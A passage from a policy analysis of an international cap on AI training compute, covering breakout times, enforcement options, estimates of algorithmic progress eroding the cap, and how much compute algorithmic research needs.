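Export controls could still help a later negotiation by giving the United States something to offer. Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a few years, after newer designs have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A US administration that wanted a cap could offer those sales in exchange for inspections. The offer will lose value as China develops its own chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but he has reported few Chinese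 orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can currently buy under licence. If China eventually stopped needing foreign suppliers, an agreement would have to track chips from Chinese factories that the United States could not cut off. So far, the controls seem to have helped the technical side of a cap more than the political side.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an obvious model for a cap. Most states that signed it agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

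Forbidden training is harder to detect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its radiation, and find traces of enriched uranium on surfaces after the equipment has gone. Chips keep no comparable trace of their past calculations. New chips are easier to track than the calculations run on them, but inspectors who miss a training run may never find the trained model, because it can be copied onto ordinary storage drives. Every additional bomb, by contrast, needs more nuclear material.

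The civilian value of AI also makes a cap harder for governments to accept. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so a country can have nuclear electricity without making weapons material. By contrast, the same AI training that might produce a dangerous model also produces a commercially valuable one, so governments would be giving up a product their companies want to sell. An agreement could compensate them with access to existing models, shared medical research or permission to buy chips for monitored sites, but these may be worth less than the models they could otherwise train.

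The lower the cap, the more organisations could violate it. Only a few companies and governments could assemble the 230,000 H100s needed to pass 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The number of actors involved in a cap at that level is comparable to that in nuclear control, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and building one has so far taken the resources of a state. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only 230 H100s, costing about $7 million, which thousands of organisations could afford, so enforcing a cap that low would mean policing far more actors.

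### How fast a violator could break out

In arms control, breakout means abandoning the limits and producing what they prohibit before others can intervene. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in late 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. A country that already had many AI chips could move much faster. The table shows how long training would take if the country could connect all its chips and run them at half their peak speed.

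| H100s available | To 10²⁴ FLOP | To 10²⁵ FLOP | To 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | To 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 117 days | 234 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 12 days | 23 days |

Real runs would take longer, because the violator would also have to prepare data, fix failures and adjust the finished model, but no government could respond before a violator with 100,000 H100s passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A more useful measure is the time needed to build something more capable than existing models. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the violator would need about four months to repeat Grok 4's training. Under a cap of 10²⁷, laboratories would already be at or beyond the current frontier, and any violation could produce a model of unknown ability. This is another argument for a low cap, though it weakens as algorithms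 improve. Methods ten times as efficient would reduce the four months to about 12 days.

Other countries would notice immediately if a government expelled the inspectors, and they could resume training too if their own chips were still intact. The United States would probably win a renewed race because it has far more hardware, which might deter China from leaving the agreement. But the same advantage would make China depend on American restraint, so Beijing might ask for some of the chips to be destroyed or moved to a third country.

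### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The mildest penalties are economic. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and be placed on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American firms need a licence to supply. Bessent has also raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China could put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

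Governments may hesitate to use even these measures. In November 2026, about two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to The Korea Times. An embargo would also leave the violator with the chips it already had.

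Faster methods would be much more dangerous. A government could sabotage a data centre with a cyberattack, cut its power or bomb it. Israel destroyed unfinished nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as the United States and China do. An attack on a data centre's electricity supply could also hit the kind of civilian infrastructure that Jiang wants both countries to protect.

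In a crisis, a government might have only minutes to decide whether a cyberattack was deliberate. A hotline would help only if the other side answered. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and that officials in Beijing may need days or longer to agree on a response. If Washington suspected a breakout while Beijing wasn't responding, it might attack a site that was complying with the limits. Force is therefore a credible penalty mainly against smaller countries and private groups. Between the two largest parties, a threat to resume training seems more credible than a threat of force.

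That difference gives smaller countries a reason to distrust the arrangement. Through the council in Scher's draft, the United States and China would at first decide how everyone else may use their chips, and either could veto action against itself. In the Tsinghua essays, Sun Chenghao says that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2". China has also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. A cap could concentrate power among companies too, because newcomers could not legally train models as large as those some companies had built before the agreement.

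Giving more countries a vote on enforcement would reduce the risk of abuse but slow decisions. If a council needed a month to agree on sanctions, a violator with a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training before the council acted, but one with 100,000 could not.

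## How quickly a fixed compute limit loses its effect

A fixed cap on training compute loses its effect as methods improve, because laboratories can train more capable models without exceeding it. How quickly this happens depends mainly on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates run from about 3× a year to about 60×, where 3× means that a given capability takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things.

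### Progress in predicting text

Early studies measured how much compute newer methods needed to reach a fixed target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best such model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the target. New methods seem to have added little when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain almost all the progress when the target is so hard that old methods might need an enormous amount.

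Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided choosing a single target by fitting one equation to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on text from Wikipedia and an older test collection. In simplified form, their equation is

L = p / (N × e^(mt))^α + q / (D × e^(nt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The constants p, q, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Better methods make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and more data, and m and n are the rates at which these effective amounts grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate m + n. The best fit implied a doubling every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which most later work rounds to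 3×.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the time it takes the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to halve. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. Ho writes in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that the method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Those abilities matter more to a treaty than the ability to predict Wikipedia articles.

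### Progress on benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. Its method also estimates the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

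Among models trained with the same recipe, the score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = k × ln(C) + b

Here k shows how much extra compute helps and b shows how good the recipe is. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better recipes can replace compute, so the yearly reduction is

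r = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a reduction of about 20× a year, while the two older families imply 4× or 5×. The full range is 1× to 50×. When the researchers tracked the models with the best recipes, whether or not they were the most capable, their central estimate rose to 9×.

They counted improvements in data as progress but left out distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model benefits from compute that does not appear in its own total.

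The same figures give a rough estimate of progress under a cap. Frontier models' scores have risen by about 0.55 a year. With training compute held constant, they would still rise by about 0.3 a year, so a gap like the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would take about two years to close instead of one. Ho, Denain and colleagues relate the score to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person takes to do them. By that relation, a rise of 0.3 a year would still triple the length of these tasks every year.

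### Catching up with existing models

A government enforcing a cap also needs to know how soon someone with little compute could reproduce a model that already exists. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, in which better methods produce capabilities that no model had before.

Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The training compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year. A mean weighted by his own judgement of the levels came to 57×, which he rounds to 60×. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and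 beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

Catching up is easier partly because the later developer knows the goal is achievable, and partly because it can learn from the earlier model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the compute. Scher includes distilled models because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. Including them seems right for a treaty that lets people keep using existing models.

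His figures are very noisy, ranging from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, although training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted mean to 44× but did not change the median.

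Some of the apparent progress may also come from developers training specifically for benchmarks, or from reasoning models that use more compute at inference. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A commenter who thought the method unreliable still expected the compute needed to reach one recent score to fall about 13-fold in the following year. The evidence that catch-up progress is faster than 3× therefore seems fairly good, but the evidence for 60× is much weaker.

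### The price of running a model

Prices are another measure, though of inference rather than training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models offering the best value, that cost fell by 5× to 10× a year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at models with public weights, which anyone can offer to run, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

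This 3× matches the 2024 estimate only by coincidence. A small distilled model can be very cheap to run even if training its teacher took a great deal of compute. The price of running the best models, by contrast, has risen by 3× to 18× a year, because they are larger and generate more text before they answer. Prices are therefore a poor guide to when a training run will fit under a cap.

### Comparing the estimates

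In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence on algorithmic progress. His best guess for its rate, counting post-training compute as well, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text generated by other models.

| Source | Reduction per year | What it measures | Data quality and distillation |
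|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | Loss, across published models | Counts only what improves text prediction |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× (1× to 50×) | Benchmark scores at the frontier | Includes better data, excludes distilled models |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× to 60× | Benchmark scores, catch-up | Includes both |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025 | About 3× after adjustments | Price of running a model at a fixed score | Includes both |
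| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 10× (2× to 50×) | Judgement from several studies | Includes better data |

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the question of whether to count the extra compute that old methods would need to match new ones, or the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. The two measures can differ, particularly if a method's gain depends on the scale of training. How quickly a cap loses its effect depends on the compute saved, because the developer is trying to reach a known capability with less compute.

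### Why the rate may be much lower

The 2024 equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this could distort the result. Laboratories with good methods may use less data because they need less. Their models then do well despite small datasets, so the fitted equation understates the effect of data and overstates how much of the improvement comes from the passing of time. If the laboratories with the best methods instead use the most data, the error is in the opposite direction.

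The estimated rate of progress has β, the exponent for data, in its denominator. The 2024 fit put β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, so Whitfill suggests, as a first guess, that the estimated rate is about nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not the yearly multiplier. A reduction of 3× a year is a growth rate of ln(3) ≈ 1.10, and a ninth of that is 0.12, or about 1.13× a year.

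Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. He and two colleagues have separately estimated progress at 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×. The factor of nine is therefore better read as a sign of how fragile these estimates are than as a correction to all of them.

Byrnes doubts that algorithmic progress has followed a steady exponential. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have improved compute efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. Programmers have also made training run faster on particular chips, but these gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed. He suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year counts some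 of these gains twice, once as better algorithms and once as more compute.

Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small 2026 model that matches GPT-2. Training it costs about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a reduction of about 600×. He guesses that this multiplies 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from faster code and 8× from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

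Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and the breakdown is a guess, but the distinction is still useful. A cap limits the number of operations, so savings from better data weaken it as much as savings from better network design. But if most of the savings came from a few large steps, past rates are a poor guide to how long the savings will continue.

### The erosion formula

Suppose that a capability now needs C₀ FLOP, that the cap is K, and that the compute needed falls by a factor r each year. After t years the capability needs C₀ / rᵗ. It fits under the cap once this equals K, so rᵗ = C₀ / K. Taking logarithms gives

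t = ln(C₀ / K) / ln(r)

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 500 times the cap of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. At r = 3, an equally capable model would fit under the cap after

t = ln(500) / ln(3) ≈ 6.21 / 1.10 ≈ 5.7 years

The formula also applies to the number of chips. If a training run needs 10,000 H100s, 16 running for the same length of time will produce the same capability once methods are 625 times as efficient. At r = 3, that takes 5.9 years.

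| Reduction per year (r) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits under 10²⁴ | 10,000 H100s become 16 | Extra time from a cap ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 5.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 7 months |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half its peak speed performs about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the estimate for GPT-4. A cluster of 16 H100s performs about 7 × 10²² FLOP under the same conditions. Under the draft agreement, a developer would still have to report the smaller run but would not have to register the smaller cluster, and satellites could not find that cluster.

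The waiting times start from the date when C₀ was correct. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a model with its capabilities could be trained under the cap in early 2031 at r = 3 and in early 2027 at r = 60. These dates may be too late, because GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait at r = 3 is 4.2 years instead of 5.7.

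The wait depends much more on r than on C₀. If Grok 4 had needed ten times as much compute, the wait at r = 3 would be only about two years longer. But at Whitfill's rate of 1.13× a year, it would take about 51 years before 10²⁴ FLOP was enough to match Grok 4. At Byrnes's rate of 1.3× a year, which leaves out data and distillation, it would take about 24 years.

The money needed to reach a given level of performance falls faster than the number of operations needed, because hardware also improves. Pilz and colleagues (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish better hardware, which provides more operations per dollar, from better algorithms, which get more performance from each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the hardware improvement at about 1.3× a year. In the second worked case, the cost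 of the chips would fall from $300 million to $480,000 through better algorithms alone, and to about $100,000 if chips also kept getting cheaper. A treaty that restricted chip production might prevent that further drop.

### What the formula assumes

All these dates assume that progress continues under a cap at the rate it had without one, so they are warnings about how soon a cap could fail rather than forecasts. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a tight cap might slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also argues that much of the measured progress reflects the growth of training runs, which a cap would stop.

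Distillation only works if a stronger model already exists for the small one to learn from. Under a cap, developers could use it to catch up with models from before the agreement, but they would then have no stronger models to learn from. Scher's rates of 16× to 60× are therefore relevant to how soon developers could again build a model like Grok 4, but they probably overstate how fast capped laboratories would surpass the best existing models. The frontier estimate of 6×, which excludes distilled models, is a better starting point for estimating that pace.

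Algorithmic progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that algorithm design is ordinary research and engineering work, which AI systems might automate relatively early. A cap would not prevent this if existing models that were still legal to run were already good enough to do the research.

A fixed cap could still have some effect even after algorithms and hardware have improved greatly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget stays fixed with one whose budget keeps growing exponentially, while both benefit from these improvements. On a test with a maximum score, the developer with the fixed budget eventually catches up because both approach 100%. On an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last indefinitely. A fixed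 cap therefore only delays a danger that begins at a definite level of skill, but it could keep models permanently weaker at open-ended work than they would otherwise have been.

### Lowering the threshold over time

The parties could keep the capability allowed under the cap constant by lowering the cap as fast as methods improve, dividing it by r each year. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and shows how many H100s, running at half their peak speed, could reach the new cap in 100 days.

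| Years since the start | Cap at r = 3 (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cap at r = 6 (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 230 | 10²⁴ | 230 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 77 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 38 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 26 | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 9 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |

At r = 3, after about two and a half years, a cluster small enough to escape registration under the draft could break the lowered ban in 100 days. The parties would then have to lower the cluster limit as well. After a little over four years, the ban would fall to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no reporting. After five years, a single H100 could break the ban in 100 days, so inspectors would have to monitor owners of individual chips as well as data centres.

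Monitoring registered sites would also take more computation. If a site declares a 100-day training run on 10,000 H100s, inspectors who re-run about 130 of its 2,400 hourly segments have a 95% chance of catching a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A secret run of 10²³ FLOP would fill fewer than six segments, so inspectors would have to re-run about 1,000 segments, roughly 40% of the declared training, to have the same chance of catching it.

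*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the amount of compute under monitoring must either start large or grow. Expanding it later would give inspectors time to gain experience and account for more of the hidden chips before the smallest clusters mattered, but each reduction in the cap would make some previously legal training illegal.

The timing of reviews matters more if progress is fast. Between annual reviews, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap triples at r = 3 but grows sixteenfold at r = 16. With reviews every two months, it grows only about 1.6-fold between reviews at r = 16. Lowering the cap on an automatic schedule would avoid repeated negotiations, but the parties would have to choose r in advance. If they lowered the cap threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, the effective compute allowed would double every year and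 be 32 times as large after five years. If methods improved by only 1.13× a year, the same schedule would soon forbid models much weaker than those the parties had originally considered safe.

An agreement could make r easier to measure. Today's researchers depend on uncertain estimates of training compute and incomplete benchmark results. The technical body in the draft would receive details of every approved run and could test the models, so it could lower the cap according to measured progress instead of a fixed schedule. However, it would measure only declared models, so it might set the cap too high if a developer kept a better method secret.

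## How much compute it takes to discover better algorithms

If methods become three times as efficient each year, it will be possible to train a model as capable as Grok 4 under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model. But researchers test new methods by training models, so a cap might also slow the research that makes it less effective. How much it would do so depends on how much compute the research needs, and on whether extra researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of compute.

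### What past innovations cost

Barnett estimated how much compute went into published innovations. He chose DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. From these two models and the earlier versions they build on, he listed 36 innovations in pre-training. For each one, he estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips where the paper gave it.

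The table shows six of the 36. The last column converts his hardware figures to H100-equivalents.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP for all reported experiments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 |
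| FlashAttention, 2022 | Moves less data in and out of memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance model size against training data | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Nine of the innovations, including ZeRO, took almost no operations to develop. Most of the nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors knew the trained model would be the same and only had to time a few training steps. Those steps could still require a lot of hardware. Developing one method for dividing training among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

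For the other 27, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The number of operations a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. This doesn't prove they needed to, because papers with more hardware tended to use more operations, as one would expect if researchers simply used the chips they had.

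Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with only as many operations as GPT-2's training took, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

His appendix gives reasons to treat the two kinds of cap differently. Of the 36 innovations, 18 fit under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute. But 11 of those 18 are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which do little to weaken a FLOP cap. Only seven of the 23 innovations that change the calculation itself fit under the cap, and the latest dates from 2021. A FLOP cap that low would have stopped most of the research that could weaken it, unless researchers had found ways to run their experiments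 with less compute.

A cap of eight H100s looks less effective at slowing algorithmic progress when the innovations are examined individually. The appendix gives hardware figures for 23 innovations, and nine of them clearly needed more than eight H100s. Seven of those nine are techniques for large-scale distributed training, which would be less useful to someone with only eight chips. Most of the innovations that help a small cluster could still have been developed under the cap.

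The draft treaties would restrict research much less than either of these hypothetical caps. Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments in a paper, whereas most drafts limit each training run. The innovation that used the most compute in his list took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so a ban on runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would not have stopped any of the 36. Twelve took more than 10²² FLOP in total, and some of their larger runs might have needed approval under Scher's draft.

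The effect of a cap on total operations would also depend on how often the allowance resets. Under one of his examples, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month, a team could in principle spread the experiments over a year, which would put 25 of the 36 innovations within reach instead of 18.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Published experiments probably account for a small part of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies.

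Barnett's totals omit failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in a larger model. A laboratory is unlikely to risk its biggest training run on a method that nobody has tried at a similar scale, so a shortage of compute could delay a method's use even if discovering it took little compute. However, a cap would shrink the biggest legal run, and with it the tests needed to prepare for that run.

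The catalogue excludes methods that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, as well as all post-training methods. Post-training experiments may have used less compute so far, which would make them harder to restrict.

Counting innovations also gives a small adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the move from older networks to the Transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. A compute budget the size of GPT-2's would have covered the experiments for the Transformer but less than 1% of those for Chinchilla.

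These gaps mostly suggest that research needs more compute than the catalogue shows. But the researchers whose work it covers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier. So although the totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, the amount they needed could be below those totals.

If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP (excluding those that took negligible compute), and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. All eight innovations from 2024 in his data already took more than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The low-compute examples behind his main finding are mostly older, so the finding may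 describe the next few years less well than the past decade.

### Labour and compute as inputs to research

Past spending cannot show how laboratories would adapt if compute became scarce. Economists study such questions with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. Here the output is better algorithms, and the main inputs are researchers' labour, H, and experimental compute, X. One common form combines the inputs into a single quantity of research effort, F. If both have equal weight, it is

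F = [½ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning that having more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning that the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of X × H.

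Suppose a laboratory starts with X = 1 and H = 1, so F = 1, and a cap then cuts its experimental compute to a tenth.

| σ | Research effort with the same staff | Staff needed to restore the original effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

At σ = 0.5, for example, F = 1 / (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) ≈ 0.18, and an unlimited number of researchers would raise it only to 0.2. At σ = 0, effort falls in proportion to compute, and adding researchers has no effect.

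Progress may not rise in proportion to research effort, because ideas may get harder to find as methods improve and researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. But σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute, determines whether a laboratory could make up for a cap on experiments by hiring more researchers.

### Why one change reverses the estimate

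In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one laboratory in one year and includes the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Where company accounts did not give wages, they used job postings, salary websites and news reports.

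If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(X / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of an operation. The estimate of σ comes from how strongly compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to staff. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second version measures the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for frontier training. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it close to the size of the best current models. This change lowers the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally,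 a value of zero means that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The reversal occurs because a frontier experiment can become more expensive even as each operation becomes cheaper. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much. The four laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is operations, which had become cheaper, this suggests that compute can replace staff. But if the input is frontier experiments, which had become more expensive, it suggests that the laboratories could not do without compute.

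The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu inferred research compute from training compute rather than observing it directly. They took a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year implies a ratio about 27 times higher. A wrong but constant ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. The second version is especially vulnerable because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and that number is one of its two inputs.

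The first estimate also varies with the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when the researchers calculate the price of compute differently. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every test. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

Under the second version, a treaty that capped the size of training runs could speed up the search for methods that work below the cap, because it would make frontier-scale experiments more plentiful. Suppose that a laboratory has 10,000 H100s for experiments. In 100 days at half their peak speed, these chips could complete less than a tenth of a training run the size of Grok 4's. If a treaty limited every run to 10²⁴ FLOP, they could complete 43 runs of that size in the same time. To make frontier-scale experiments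 scarcer, a treaty would have to reduce research compute by a larger factor than it reduced the largest run.

### What happens when compute growth slows

A treaty that restricted the total supply of chips could have a much stronger effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined what would happen if experimental compute were the only input to algorithmic progress. They measured capability with the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

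They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

growth rate of A = k × X^λ / A^δ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and δ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. As A rises, further improvements take more work, so X has to keep growing to keep A growing at a steady rate. In the long run, A grows at λ/δ times the growth rate of X.

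The argument also uses the observation that time horizons and OpenAI's research and development compute have both grown at roughly constant rates in recent years. Under the model, this implies that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If training compute and experimental compute both grow half as fast, algorithms and everything else that depends on effective compute also improve half as fast. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

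Adding human labour changes this result only slightly. In a version where labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and σ equals 1, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50% if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Compute still has the larger effect because it also makes the trained models larger, and because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute.

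To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The theory predicts a straight line between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the time horizon, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and about 95% after adjusting for differences in the balance between model size and data. But the test covers only two families, the lines flatten slightly at the top, and other theories would predict the same pattern.

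They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years behind the trend. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays would be longer.

The assumption that the horizon grows at a steady rate has since become harder to defend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites updated METR figures in which the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, something other than compute contributed to the faster pace.

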